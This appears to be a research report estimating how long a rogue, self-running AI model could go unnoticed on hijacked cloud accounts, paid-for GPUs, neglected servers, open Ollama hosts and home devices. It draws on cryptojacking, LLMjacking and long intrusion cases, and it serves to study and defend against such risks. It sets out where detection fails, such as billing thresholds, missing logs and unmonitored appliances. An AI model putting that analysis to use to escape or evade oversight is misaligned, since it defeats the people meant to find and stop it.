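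Size still limits what a model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, but some of the strongest are very large. Kimi K3, which ranked third in overall intelligence at release, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, has 1.56 TB of weights. A model that fits on one GPU could run in many more places, but it would probably be worse at earning money, breaking into well-defended systems and avoiding mistakes that expose it.

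The practitioners also assume that someone is monitoring the network. Sophos often found that victims had no usable logs, and small firms may have nobody who looks at network traffic. Even where people are watching, heavy use doesn't always lead them to act. OpenAI, for example, was slow to respond to its own agents' traffic.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since the experts are talking about large models on closely monitored company networks, while the researchers are mostly concerned with smaller models and weaker defences. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to put a model on a real company's server with management's consent but without telling the security team, and measure how long the team took to notice. For now, the best evidence on how soon owners notice a heavy, unauthorised load comes from criminals' existing use of other people's computers.

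## How soon is misuse of cloud GPUs noticed?

In March 2026, thieves with a stolen key spent METR's AI credits for three weeks before its staff noticed. This seems to be the best public measurement of how long misuse of cloud AI computing can go unnoticed, although it is only one case. Most other published figures measure how quickly thieves started, not how soon anyone caught them.

Cloud GPUs are the most natural place for a large model to run, and someone is billed for every hour of use. Whether the bill would expose a rogue instance depends on whether it runs on a hijacked account or on GPUs that it or its human operators pay for.

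### Miners start within minutes

Cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission, is a useful comparison because it also puts a heavy load on machines that someone else pays for. According to SecureWorld (2021), Google found that in 58% of cryptojacking cases on cloud machines, the intruders downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of getting in. Google concluded that people could rarely intervene in time and that owners needed automatic defences.

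Intruders have also become quick to exploit new weaknesses. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes several cases in which they installed cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of the public disclosure of a serious flaw in a popular web framework.

*GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, gives the fullest account of a single campaign. Starting on 2 November 2025, intruders used stolen credentials to get into customers' accounts and had miners running within 10 minutes. They set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target size of 20 and a maximum of 999. For some groups, they requested GPUs and other hardware designed for AI. They also took steps to make the machines slower to delete.

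AWS's security tool, GuardDuty, raised alerts, and the company's engineers noticed the same techniques in several customers' accounts, a pattern no single customer could have seen. AWS says it alerted customers quickly, but it gives no times, and its report is partly an advertisement for the tool.

A rogue AI would not trigger some of the alerts raised in this campaign. GuardDuty checks for connections to known mining services and for mining programs, neither of which a model would need. It also checks for unusual account behavior, such as a login from an unfamiliar network, which could catch any intruder. But a model would probably be less conspicuous than these miners, because even a very large model needs only a few servers, while the miners' 14 groups of 20 machines total 280.

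Detection times may be lacking because owners rarely hire investigators when their cloud resources are hijacked. Google Cloud reports that in the cloud cases Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025, intruders were after data in 73% and hijacked cloud resources in only 5%. Even the examples of hijacking involve messaging and document-sharing services rather than GPUs. An owner who finds a cryptocurrency miner can presumably delete it and dispute the bill with the cloud company without paying investigators to work out when it arrived.

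Some data thieves in the same set of cases kept their access for much longer than a billing cycle. One group with links to Iran kept it for more than two years, and another intruder used the BRICKSTORM backdoor undetected for at least 18 months. These are extreme examples, and the intruders were skilled spies who ran up no large computing bill that could have exposed them.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

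In LLMjacking, thieves use someone else's paid access to AI models, often with a stolen API key. An API key is a kind of password that lets a program send requests to a developer's models at the key owner's expense. LLMjackers run inference, as a rogue instance would, but on the developer's machines or a cloud company's. Thieves who hijack GPUs to mine cryptocurrency are closer to a rogue instance in where the work happens, though the work itself is different.

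METR (2026) described its own case in August. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page. A software flaw silently switched off the login, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, took a key for publicly available models, and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. The developer of the models had given METR the credits for free, so this figure is their commercial value and not money that METR lost (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

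METR's staff were used to enormous volumes of AI use because they test models for a living. They were also used to error messages about exceeding usage limits, many of which were spurious. Their internal dashboard did not show these errors to everyone. Because METR was not paying for the usage, it had no bill to check and no budget to run out, and the developer offered no way to cap spending on the key. Staff discovered the theft when they recognised that a large increase in use was not part of any evaluation.

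Three weeks is a long time for spending of about $29,000 a day to continue. At the H100 prices that Air and colleagues give, that would rent roughly 300 to 480 GPUs around the clock. A model with 5 TB of weights, a plausible size for a leading closed model, would need at least 64 H100s just to hold it, costing about $3,800 to $6,100 a day. The thief's daily spending would therefore have paid for enough GPUs to hold five to seven copies of such a model.

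The developer hosted the models and could also have seen the increase. METR writes that it alerted the developer, which suggests that the developer had not raised the matter first. This is understandable, because a developer would expect an organisation that tests models to send many unusual requests. But it means that neither of the two parties best placed to notice the increase did so for three weeks.

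The same thing could happen inside an AI company, where heavy use of GPUs is normal and no outsider receives a bill. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue internal deployment. The company's staff would then have the same problem as METR's staff, who had to tell unauthorised AI use from a great deal of authorised use.

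METR's case was probably unusual in having no bill. Since the theft, METR has added spending alerts where it can and now monitors its keys for unusual use. Many businesses already had such alerts, which might have revealed the theft within days.

The evidence that LLMjacking is common is better than the evidence on how long it lasts. Sysdig, which sells cloud monitoring and so has an interest in the subject, describes LLMjacking's growth from a few cases in 2024 into a commercial market by early 2026. CrowdStrike, another vendor, also found it growing between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Business Standard (2026). METR's experience is consistent with this. In May 2026 a second group targeted METR, apparently for money and possibly for access to the most advanced models. METR learned of these attackers from a tip-off.

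CrowdStrike also describes "cost harvesting", in which attackers generate AI use to run up the victim's bill. Because they want the bill to hurt, the victim will eventually learn of it. A rogue instance would prefer a small bill and would run up only the charges its work required.

### What a bill can reveal

| Case | Published time | What it measures | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2021 figures, from SecureWorld | 22 seconds in 58% of cases | Break-in to download of mining software | – |
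| Web framework flaw, from Google Cloud | About 48 hours | Disclosure of the flaw to first miners | – |
| Mining campaign of November 2025, from AWS | 10 minutes | Break-in to running miners | Security tool, and a pattern across customers |
| Stolen key, from METR | Three weeks | Length of the misuse | Staff who could not explain the increase |

Only METR's figure indicates how long the misuse lasted, but the billing cycle allows another estimate. If nobody checks the account until the monthly invoice comes, a hijacking that starts on a random day will run for about 15 days on average before the invoice, and for a month at most. Someone then has to read the invoice and question it.

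A spending alert can be much faster if the extra cost is large compared with the account's usual bill. Suppose a small firm normally spends $500 a month on cloud services and has set an alert for when the month's total passes $600. On the first of the month, someone starts a copy of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on two H100s in the firm's account. The GPUs add $120 to $192 a day, so the alert goes off between the third and the fifth day.

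Suppose a larger company spends $50,000 a month and has set its alert at $60,000. The same copy adds at most $5,760 in 30 days, so the alert never goes off. A 5 TB model on 64 GPUs would trigger it between the eighth and the eleventh day. An alert on total spending therefore works well for a large model on a small account but can miss a small model on a large account. Alerts for individual services would work better, because a company that has never rented a GPU would see the first rental as a new line on its bill.

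A company gets no cloud bill for its own machines, but miners might draw its attention to a server where a rogue instance is running. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that used honeypots to imitate model servers left open to the internet, recorded attackers who tried to take over the machines for mining. A rogue instance on a poorly protected GPU server might therefore have to compete with miners.

### When someone pays for the GPUs

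If a rogue instance or its operators pay for the GPUs, nobody gets an unexpected bill. Anyone who lost money to the model may complain to the police or a bank, but investigators would first have to trace the money to the cloud company. None of the published detection times covers this situation.

The cloud company could check who the customer is, what the customer is doing, or both. Banks have long had to verify customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same for large cloud companies. They would have to keep records tied to verified identities, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers who wanted computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is meant to control the training of the most advanced models. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less computing power, so a rogue instance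 could stay well below the threshold.

Identity checks at GPU companies vary widely. In an online debate about whether AI agents could rent computers, one participant said they had rented three servers with eight H100s each in the previous week without any identity check. This is one anecdote, and rules have tightened since, but 24 H100s would be enough to run most models whose hardware needs are public.

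Some developers check users' identities, but only for access to their own models. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a passport or other government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie. These checks make it harder to misuse Claude through an account, but they don't affect a copy running elsewhere.

Monitoring what customers do is technically harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a possible way to recognise when customers are training advanced models. A cloud company would first list the hardware set-ups that make such training practical. To learn what different kinds of work look like, it would then run or simulate them on those set-ups and record data such as how the machines behave. Finally, it would ask customers what they plan to do and compare their answers with what it observes.

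Such methods can distinguish training from other work quite accurately when customers cooperate. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. It adds that a customer turned away by one company can spread the work over several others.

A rogue instance might not need to disguise its workload. If the cloud company asked what the GPUs were for, "inference" would be a truthful answer, and many legitimate customers would give the same one. Even a perfect workload classifier would only confirm it. To recognise the model, the company would need to know that a particular set of weights had been exfiltrated and have some way of looking for it on customers' machines, which raises privacy problems. The published proposals do little to solve this because they are mostly about training.

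### The law in late 2026

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold accounts. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that the companies would also have had to take responsibility for their foreign resellers, certify their procedures every year, and report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

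The Commerce Department's text shows that requiring identity verification was still a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, also describes it as a rule that could impose such duties in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, treats identity verification as already imposed by a presidential order.

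Existing rules are mainly about keeping advanced chips from China. In January 2026, the US government set conditions for selling certain chips to Chinese buyers (Federal Register, 2026). One requires buyers to check their own customers rigorously, so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, it is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose parent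 company is headquartered in one of those places.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. Even the 32 H200s in NVIDIA's guide for Kimi K3, which calculate at the same speed as H100s, reach only about 4% of it.

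The rule may still make it harder to rent GPUs under a false identity, because data centres have to find out who their larger customers are and who owns them. Those already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). But the rule doesn't require anyone to check which model a customer is running. It also formally removed the export classification for AI model weights, which a January 2025 rule had created and which the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Stealing weights is still illegal under other laws.

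Nvidia and its sellers have since gone further than the rule in some respects, mainly with "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), some sellers won't supply a neocloud if any of its capacity goes to Chinese firms. Faisal relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

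On 30 November, Nvidia also announced that neoclouds outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be. This check could reveal that someone had moved a GPU to another country, but it would not detect a rogue instance on a GPU that had stayed in its proper data centre.

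### Could anyone shut down hidden clusters?

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication argued that if AI agents ran on many hidden computing clusters, it would be impractical for authorities to shut most of them down. Its authors disagreed about how large such a population could become.

Supporters of the argument say that each cluster would be small. A few servers running inference don't use enough electricity to stand out, and they could be in any of many countries. If the agents worked in separate groups, each with its own security, finding one group would not necessarily lead investigators to the others. Supporters compare these groups to hacker networks and insurgencies, which governments have rarely eliminated completely.

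Critics reply that the agents become easier to find as their operations grow, because more work leaves more evidence. They accept that it may be hard to stop AI agents from making money through crime, but think it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power, because advanced GPUs are expensive, few companies make them, and governments could require sellers and cloud companies to check their customers.

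Both sides could be right. Suppose there are 100 hidden clusters, and each has a 30% chance per month of being found and shut down, regardless of what happens to the rest. After six months about 12 are left, and after a year one or two. By then the authorities have removed nearly all of them, but there is still a 75% chance that at least one is running. If the surviving clusters can set up replacements as quickly as the authorities shut clusters down, the number doesn't fall at all. Payment matters most here, because agents that can't pay for new GPUs can't replace the ones they lose unless they hijack others.

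The calculation favors the agents by assuming that discoveries are independent. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and a seized server might contain records of payments or messages that led to other copies. The calculation also assumes that the search effort stays constant, but the authorities would probably search harder after the first discovery.

Some supporters claim less than the wording of METR's conclusion might suggest. In the online debate, one of them did not expect rogue AIs to control even 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought the AIs' position would worsen as people handled newer chips more carefully. This supporter claimed only that AIs about as capable as humans might be difficult to shut down entirely, even with a concerted global effort. Critics who doubt that rogue AIs could compete with large companies for computing power can accept this.

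Events in November 2026 give the critics some support. Within two weeks of the new American rule taking effect, Nvidia was demanding information from neoclouds and checking the location of GPUs abroad, which shows how much influence one supplier has over who can rent its chips. But these measures apply to large customers and new chips, and many older GPUs are already in use worldwide. Nvidia introduced the location check because of possible smuggling, so some chips may already be beyond its control.

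Blocking payments also requires knowing that a rogue model exists and which payments are coming from it. Until then, the cloud company would have no more reason to refuse the model's money than any other customer's. A copy that paid for its GPUs could therefore run undetected for much longer than the three weeks in METR's case, but no published measurement shows how much longer.

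## How long do intruders last on servers and network equipment that nobody monitors?

Intruders have gone unnoticed for years on machines that nobody monitors. One group kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, and another left traces on an organisation's Linux servers going back almost ten years. A rogue instance could also go unnoticed on such machines, but most of the equipment in these cases could not have run a large model at a useful speed.

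### Why nobody is watching

Endpoint monitoring software has to run on the computer it monitors. Companies can install it on laptops and most servers, but a firewall, VPN gateway or storage appliance usually runs its manufacturer's own system, which doesn't support it. Kutscher adds that these devices have very little storage, so investigators who examine one later may find few traces of an intruder.

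*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies often have poor lists of their appliances, that security teams don't monitor these appliances, and that their logs don't reach the central system that analysts use. Companies meant to retire some of these appliances but never did.

Ordinary Linux servers can run endpoint monitoring, but their owners don't always install it. After a long intrusion at SK Telecom, South Korea's leading mobile carrier, investigators recommended endpoint monitoring for the company's servers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government*.

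Defenders can still detect an intruder on an unmonitored machine from its connections to other machines. An appliance normally contacts the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports, and it should rarely log in to an office computer. Yoder and colleagues therefore treat any other connections as very suspicious. This method works only if someone knows the appliance exists and checks its traffic.

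### The longest cases

The 393-day average for the BRICKSTORM backdoor comes from U.S. intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, many of them at law firms and technology companies. Mandiant attributes them to spies with suspected links to China. The figure is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's medians of 14 days for all cases and 122 for espionage. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor from the machine, and investigators found it only in old backups.

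Other investigators found intrusions of similar length. US and Canadian agencies described the backdoor in *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed* reports that intruders had access to one victim's systems from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, or at least 491 days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Volexity discovered BRICKSTORM on a storage appliance in September 2025, at least 18 months after the intruders got in. Neither account names the victim, and the dates are close enough that both could describe the same organisation.

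The intruders in Volexity's case came back after the clean-up, using stolen administrator credentials. Investigators then learned that the same group had compromised a firewall at the company that managed the victim's computers, which left it another way in after the victim's own machines were cleaned. Investigators believe the group first reached the victim through that firewall.

Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, stayed even longer. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024, reports signs that the group kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies found these signs while responding to incidents at infrastructure organisations, including energy and water companies. The group did very little once it had working accounts. At one victim,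 it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, apparently to keep its access current. The agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, so it could wait. A rogue instance would also be hard to notice if it waited like this, but it would get nothing done in the meantime.

Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. Talos, the security research team at the network equipment maker Cisco, investigated some of these intrusions and found that in one case the group had kept access for over three years.

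CISA had seen the group on federal networks before anyone found it at the telecommunications companies, but thought the activity was a separate campaign, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's findings and tips from industry helped law enforcement obtain copies of servers that the group had rented. The copies showed how far the campaign reached and allowed officials to warn victims. Here too, defenders detected the intruders before they recognized what they had found, and the best evidence was on rented machines outside any victim's network.

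The investigation began in late spring 2024, but officials confirmed in December that the intruders still had access, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Several companies later announced that they had removed or contained the group, though officials and outside experts quoted by CyberScoop doubted that the problem was over.

The SK Telecom case involved ordinary Linux servers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) reports that investigators checked all 42,605 of the company's servers and found malware on 28. The intruders first got in on 6 August 2021. The company detected them on 19 April 2025 (MLex, *SK Telecom data breach exposes long-hidden malware, some 27 million IMSIs*, 2025), so the dwell time was 1,352 days.

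SK Telecom missed a chance to find the intruders in February 2022, 201 days after they first got in, when a server restarted abnormally. Staff reviewed only one of the server's six logs, and the government later concluded that the other five could have exposed the intrusion. The company discovered the intruders in 2025, a day after they copied 9.82 gigabytes of customer data, so the transfer may have given them away. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter is almost three times as large as that data.

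The longest case, which came to light in June 2026, went undetected for nearly a decade, according to Sygnia, the security firm that investigated it. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how a group called Velvet Ant altered the login software on Linux servers in a part of a network with no direct internet connection. The oldest traces show that the group was there in 2016, but they don't prove that it had access the whole time. According to The Hacker News (2026), each time defenders find one of Velvet Ant's footholds, the group moves to equipment that is watched less closely.

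Hacked organisations sometimes learn of an intrusion from the people it harms. South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), found that criminals had used unauthorised mobile base stations to reach the network of KT, another carrier, between 8 October 2024 and 5 September 2025. KT learned of the problem after customers complained about fraudulent payments.

| Case | Where the intruders were | Time unnoticed | How it came to light |
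|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM, Mandiant's cases | Appliances and virtualisation servers | 393 days on average | In several cases, analysis of old backups |
| BRICKSTORM, Volexity's case | Storage appliance | At least 18 months | Incident investigation |
| Volt Typhoon | Infrastructure companies' networks | At least 5 years at some victims | US agencies' incident investigations |
| Salt Typhoon | Telecommunications equipment | Over 3 years in one instance | For the campaign, CISA's work on federal networks and industry tips |
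| SK Telecom | Linux servers | 1,352 days | Detection a day after a large data theft |
| KT's mobile network | Connections from unauthorised base stations | 332 days | Customers' complaints |
| Velvet Ant | Linux servers | Nearly 10 years | Incident investigation |

These cases drew attention partly because they lasted so long, so they can't show how long a typical intrusion on a neglected machine lasts. They do show that an intrusion can continue for years if the intruder causes no trouble elsewhere. Some such intrusions may still be going on. The Stack reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that searched for BRICKSTORM to find that it had been in their networks for some time.

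Those organisations knew what to search for, because Mandiant had published patterns that match the backdoor's code. A developer that knew its weights had been stolen could publish a similar fingerprint for them. A file of many gigabytes should also be much easier to spot in a backup than a small backdoor. But nobody would have a fingerprint to search for until the developer noticed the theft. A match with an open-weight model would prove nothing, because anyone can download one.

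### When the logs run out

The usual 90 days of logs cover only the last 23% of a 393-day intrusion and about 5% of a five-year one, so investigators can't tell from the logs alone when either began.

Yoder and colleagues report that in many BRICKSTORM cases, the evidence of the first break-in had expired before anyone discovered the intrusion. The 393-day average must therefore rest partly on other traces, and it could be too low if the missing evidence was from the earliest days. Mandiant ran into the problem again in later work. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) reported in February that spies had exploited a flaw in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024, but could not confirm how the spies first got into the victims' networks.

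The Korea Times' *27 mil. user records leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025) reports that SK Telecom's firewall logs began on 3 December 2024, so they covered only the last 137 of the intrusion's 1,352 days. Investigators could still date the malware, presumably from traces on the servers. Their interim report put the first infection on 15 June 2022, but they revised this to ten months earlier in their final report. Nobody can tell whether the intruders took any data between June 2022 and the start of the logs, a period of about two and a half years.

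Sygnia could trace Velvet Ant back to 2016 only because the group's tools kept records of stolen passwords and typed commands. Without those records, the intrusion might have seemed years shorter.

KT's case was worse because the company had destroyed some of the evidence. Apart from the base stations, the regulator found malware on 38 KT servers but could not establish what had happened on them because the relevant network logs were missing. KT had known about the infections since March 2024, dealt with them without telling the authorities, and later deleted logs from 10 servers. The regulator extended its investigation to the servers in November 2025, about 20 months after KT found the malware. The owner of a computer running a rogue copy could also conceal its discovery, for instance to avoid embarrassment, and the discovery would then help nobody else.

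If a machine's logs covered only a short period, investigators would find it harder to establish when a rogue copy arrived, where it came from and what other machines it had reached. They would need those answers to find the remaining copies, so missing logs could delay containment even after someone had recognised the model.

### Quiet machines are usually weak machines

A backdoor of a few megabytes fits on a router, but a capable model needs at least tens of gigabytes of memory and usually a GPU. The devices where intruders last longest mostly have neither. Storage appliances may have room for the weights, but they lack the processors to run them at a useful speed.

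The reason is probably economic. Companies forget about equipment that is cheap and works without attention, while a server with several modern GPUs is expensive and usually has people waiting to use it.

Virtualisation servers, powerful computers that each run many virtual machines, are a partial exception. The group behind BRICKSTORM consistently targeted them. They often have plenty of memory but no GPU. If such a server can read 200 gigabytes per second from memory, it could run a 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits at about seven tokens per second, or 640,000 tokens a day. That might be enough for slow work. But the model would use nearly all of the server's memory bandwidth, so the people using its other virtual machines would probably complain.

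Neglected servers with GPUs would hide a model for a long time and have enough computing power to run it. A university laboratory might keep a machine running after the student who maintained it has left, or a company might abandon an AI project but leave its server on. Such machines surely exist, but there seem to be no published figures on how many there are or how long intruders last on them. None of the long cases above gives a dwell time for a GPU server.

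Forgotten machines would tend to be older, which limits the models they can hold. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, since the weights would take up 13.5 gigabytes. It could not hold Kimi K3, whose weights are more than 100 times as large. As small models improve, more of these machines will be able to run a capable model, so their limited memory will offer less protection.

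A model also doesn't have to run on every machine it uses. In the University of Toronto experiment, machines without GPUs carried out instructions from a model running elsewhere. The long dwell times could apply to these machines even if the computer running the model stayed hidden for only a few days. Another copy of the model might then take over any machines that defenders had not found.

### AI servers left open to the internet

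Many people already run AI models on computers that no AI company or security team supervises. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. By default, it accepts connections only from that computer, but owners can open it to the internet. Over 293 days, the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 of these open servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in January and said that a little over 30% of the servers were in China.

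Most of the servers were not reachable all the time. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 36% of them only once. About 23,000, or 13%, were observed more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations, which is an average of about 240 per server. If the researchers scanned each address about once a day, a typical server in this group was reachable for most of the study.

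The share of servers on home connections is uncertain. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line networks, which include home internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecommunications and residential networks, and 32% belonged to the largest cloud companies. Businesses use fixed lines too, so neither classification gives the share on home connections. The internet address of a home connection often changes, so the survey may have counted some machines more than once and failed to capture how long they stayed online.

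For a rogue instance, the most relevant servers are a subset of 5,000 that were reachable 87% of the time. They ran an average of 1.8 models each, so an additional model would not look out of place. According to SentinelLABS, strangers can use the persistent servers' computing power without a login, usage monitoring or a bill, while the owner pays for the electricity.

The survey is weaker evidence about how soon the owners would notice an intruder. A server that stays open for months suggests its owner either doesn't know it's open or doesn't mind. But the same owner might notice at once if the machine became slow. Some of the servers may also be honeypots. And sending requests to the owner's model is different from installing another one.

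Most of these machines also seem to be small. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit compression. At 4 bits, models of that size take up 4 to 7 gigabytes. SentinelLABS attributes the model sizes and compression to the limits of ordinary hardware, though a computer running a small model may have memory to spare.

The typical server matters less than the best ones, because a rogue instance needs only one suitable host. If one in 100 of the 5,000 most available servers could hold the 119-gigabyte Qwen model from the Palisade experiments, there would be 50 possible hosts. The survey doesn't show whether the true number is higher or lower. It also omits machines that run models but don't accept connections from the internet, and there may be many more of those.

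### What defenders recommend

Yoder and colleagues advise organisations to start by listing all their equipment, including appliances that security software doesn't cover. A company can begin with the types of device that every organisation has, then ask each department about specialised ones. Finally, it can scan its network for addresses that respond but don't appear in its monitoring system. This scan could also reveal a forgotten GPU server.

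Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending copies from network devices to central storage. A company would need at least 13 months of logs to cover even the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Cisco Talos suggests watching for a drop or gap in a device's normal logging, and keeping the authoritative copy of its settings elsewhere. CISA advises organisations to plan to replace equipment before its manufacturer stops supporting it.

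These measures would probably work better against backdoors on appliances than against a model on a GPU server, where unusual traffic stands out much less. A record of who is using each GPU, and for what, would help more.

SentinelLABS recommends that open AI servers have the same login requirements, monitoring and network controls as any other system reachable from the internet. A cloud company can enforce these measures by disabling a customer's server. Nobody has similar power over a computer in someone's home. The researchers could not determine the network type of 16 to 19% of the surveyed servers, depending on the method. A security team that recognised a rogue model on one of those machines might not know whom to contact.

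## How long can software run unnoticed on home computers and smart devices?

Criminals used millions of home computers for about eight years through a botnet called 911 S5, and probably few of the owners knew. Households have no security team and rarely keep logs, so an outsider usually discovers the infection, often while investigating a fraud against someone else. A rogue instance could also stay hidden on home devices for a long time, but most of them can run only a small model, and slowly.

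### Botnets that lasted for years

911 S5's malware spread from 2014 to July 2022, partly through VPN programs and pirated software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. The man accused of running the botnet allegedly took in about $99 million between 2018 and 2022 by selling criminals the use of the infected computers' internet connections. His customers wanted these connections, rather than computing power, so that banks and shops would see an ordinary household instead of a criminal in another country.

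A rogue instance could use home connections for the same purpose. If it ran on a rented server and sent its traffic through a family's home connection, a victim who traced an attack would find the innocent family. The victim might notice the attack immediately but take much longer to find the model.

The US government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits came through 911 S5, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. But investigators first focused on the botnet because of a much smaller fraud, in which criminals used stolen credit cards to place about 2,525 orders with an online shop for the US military. Fraud checks and investigators stopped most of the orders.

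The size of the botnet is uncertain. Investigators linked it to more than 19 million internet addresses, but SiliconANGLE's *Department of Justice says it has taken down a large botnet* (2024) points out that an address doesn't correspond to a single computer. A home computer that stays infected for years may appear under many addresses. If each computer used five addresses on average, the botnet would have included about 3.8 million computers, consistent with the Justice Department's description of "millions".

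The original service ended in July 2022, but someone tried to rebuild it under another name. In May 2024, police arrested the alleged operator and seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers. The U.S. Department of Justice says this also closed the existing backdoors. If some of those backdoors dated from the original service, they had stayed on people's computers for at least 22 months after it ended.

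Other infections begin before the owner opens the box. BADBOX 2.0 used cheap devices running Android's open-source software, and Google says criminals had installed malware on them in advance. The owner never sees such a device working normally, so there is no change to notice. If it is slow, the owner may assume that all cheap TV boxes are.

HUMAN Security (2025), a company that investigates online fraud, disclosed BADBOX 2.0 in March 2025. It counted more than a million infected devices and had partly disrupted the operation with Google and others. In July, Google sued the operators and put the number at more than 10 million. The difference could come from growth, better counting or both. Google's advertising team had spotted the fraud because the devices generated fake advertising traffic.

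BADBOX 2.0 expanded an operation that HUMAN Security had exposed 17 months earlier, in October 2023. Publicity and partial disruption evidently didn't stop the criminals for long. Claremont Graduate University's *BADBOX 2.0 Case Study* (2025) calls the later version the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs.

A smaller network may have lasted longer than either of these. In May 2025 the US Justice Department charged four men over Anyproxy and 5socks, two websites that sold access to hacked routers, many of them old models. 5socks advertised that it had been working since 2004, but that is a sales claim and doesn't show that any router stayed infected for 20 years. The site offered more than 7,000 connections, but researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen saw only about 1,000 active devices a week on average. A network that small affects the internet much less than BADBOX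 2.0 did, which may have helped it last.

### One device and the whole network

A botnet's age doesn't show how long any one device stayed infected. Some router malware exists only in working memory and disappears when the owner restarts the device, but it may get back in an hour later through the same security flaw. A botnet can last for years even if each infection is short, as long as it gains devices as fast as it loses them.

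A device can also stay infected long after its network is exposed, and this case matters more for rogue models. Suppose a family buys an infected TV box in January, and in June researchers expose the botnet it belongs to. Newspapers report the discovery, but the family doesn't see the news and keeps the box for four years. The box is infected for 48 months, but the network goes unnoticed for only the first five. During the other 43, anyone who looked up the box's model could have found out about the infection.

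None of the published accounts of these botnets measures how long a typical device stayed infected. This would be hard to measure, because researchers mostly see a device when it contacts a server they control, and a device that goes silent may be clean, switched off or using a new address.

A botnet can remain on home devices after its attacks have made it well known. Aisuru, a botnet made up largely of routers and cameras, floods websites with traffic until they fail. Security researchers described it in August 2024, and more than a year later it was still setting records for the size of its attacks. Kimwolf, a related botnet, drew attention for the same kind of attack. It infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

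The people who uncovered these networks were mostly investigating the harm they did, such as fake advertising traffic, stolen credit cards or floods of data. A model copy that only ran inference on a home computer would cause none of this. If it committed fraud to earn money, these botnets suggest that someone would eventually trace the fraud to a network of infected home devices, though this took years with 911 S5.

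### Hidden mining on gaming computers

Gaming computers are the home machines best suited to running a model because they have powerful graphics cards. Criminals have secretly mined cryptocurrency on them for years. Two older cases give some idea of how long owners take to notice.

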